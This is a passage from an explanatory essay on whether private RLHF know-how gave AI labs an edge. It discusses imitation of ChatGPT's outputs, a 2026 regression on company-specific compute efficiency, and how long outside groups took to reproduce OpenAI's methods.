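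A well-funded company with a base model could therefore afford a single PPO run. But ten failed runs would take ten weeks, so missing know-how raised the computing bill, and a team with plenty of GPUs could make up for some of what it didn't know. This makes it hard to tell whether a lack of know-how or a lack of computing power held a given group back.

### Copying the answers instead of the method

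Imitators could also skip RLHF and train directly on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman told Patel that the moat is weaker because a developer can clone another model's outputs or use that model as a judge to compare answers. He expected that some smaller companies were doing this to get started, and thought the larger ones probably weren't, because it violates terms of service and would hurt their pride. He said that doing this "catches you up to a large extent."

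In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well other models could imitate ChatGPT by training on its outputs. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing site, and used them to fine-tune GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained for one pass over the data with the ordinary next-token objective, without a reward model, PPO or any human labels of their own.

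In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings showed similar trends. But on tests of exam questions, factual knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, but training on more conversations didn't.

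In one example, both models explain how actor-critic methods, which have a value head and include PPO, improve on REINFORCE. Both answers have an overview, a tidy list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is wrong throughout. For example, it claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE needs no critic. A crowdworker without a background in reinforcement learning would have had trouble telling the two answers apart.

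RLHF had also been judged a success based on people's preferences between answers, and imitation reproduced much of that visible effect with a short fine-tuning run. The knowledge it failed to reproduce came mainly from pretraining, so better PPO settings wouldn't have supplied it either. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open developers should work on better base models. However, they didn't train an RLHF model from the same LLaMA base, so their experiment can't show how much PPO would have added to imitation.

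Narrower imitation worked much better. Models trained on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia approached ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Gudibande and colleagues also expected imitation to be a useful replacement for expensive human data once a base model was strong enough. A few months later, this worked for Zephyr, which had a stronger base model and was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's judgments, combining both of the shortcuts Schulman described.

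DPO and imitation therefore removed different obstacles. A judge like GPT-4 can supply the comparisons DPO needs, but a method like DPO is still needed to train a model on them. The combination didn't work right away, because DPO took several months of trial and error with data and settings.

Imitation also requires that someone else has already built the original model. An imitator copies that model's behavior at one point in time and has to collect new answers when the model improves. Knowing the training method would let the imitator train successive models of its own, which is why RAND considers some insights more valuable than any single stolen model.

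### How much private technique matters overall

If private know-how were decisive, some companies should get far more out of the same amount of computing power than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

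$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, adjusted for guessing, and $c$ is the computing power used to train it. $\delta_t$ measures progress shared by all developers in a period, $\nu_j$ the advantage of a particular company, and $\varepsilon$ whatever is specific to one model. ($\beta_0$ and $\beta_c$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

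A company's advantage is equivalent to multiplying its computing power by $10^{\nu_j/\beta_c}$. For Microsoft, $\nu_j$ is 1.407 and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so its models performed as if they had used about 60 times as much computing power as those of small developers. The estimate for OpenAI works out to about 10 times, but its standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so it is consistent with OpenAI having no advantage.

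Differences between companies explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Two models from the same company could differ by a factor of more than 40 in how efficiently they used computing power. On these figures, a newcomer who knew OpenAI's methods perfectly but had a small budget would still have fallen well short of the leading models.

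The study provides little evidence about RLHF in particular. A method would show up in $\delta_t$ if everyone knew it, in $\nu_j$ if only one company knew it, and in $\varepsilon$ if it was used well in a single model. The company term $\nu_j$ also includes the effects of better datasets, stronger teacher models and good engineering. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of computing power for some of the largest proprietary models, although their main result held without those estimates. They also left out reasoning models.

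Their test also measures something that RLHF is barely meant to improve. With InstructGPT, RLHF greatly improved people's ratings of the model's answers, while PPO on its own lowered some benchmark scores. A company could therefore be years ahead in RLHF without scoring any higher on MMLU-Pro.

In 2026, a safety researcher outside the AI companies, with many contacts inside them, guessed that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing all semi-public information, including rumors, 2.5 months early. Employees the researcher asked tended to give similar answers. The researcher rates alignment training techniques as the most important part of what insiders know, and algorithms and architectures as the least important. For example, companies have published little about the training that shapes a model's character. Alignment training techniques are the closest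 present-day relatives of InstructGPT's RLHF, so the estimate is compatible with a small advantage overall and a larger one in this area.

The estimate is for information that helps make AI safe, and for someone who already hears a lot of private news. A newcomer trying to copy a model might gain much more. The estimate is also for 2026, when open-weight developers publish far more than they did in 2022. Learning what a company knows is worth less than being able to run its experiments, which is consistent with Collins's account of laser builders.

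Publication dates give a rough idea of the delay in the earlier period. OpenAI released its summarization work in September 2020, and Huang and colleagues published their reproduction three and a half years later. For most of that time, few outsiders were trying to reproduce it. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and a public program for the whole pipeline followed within about six weeks, in the trlX tutorial that Weights & Biases published on 10 January 2023. A reproduction that documented the details and matched the behavior OpenAI had reported took another 14 months.
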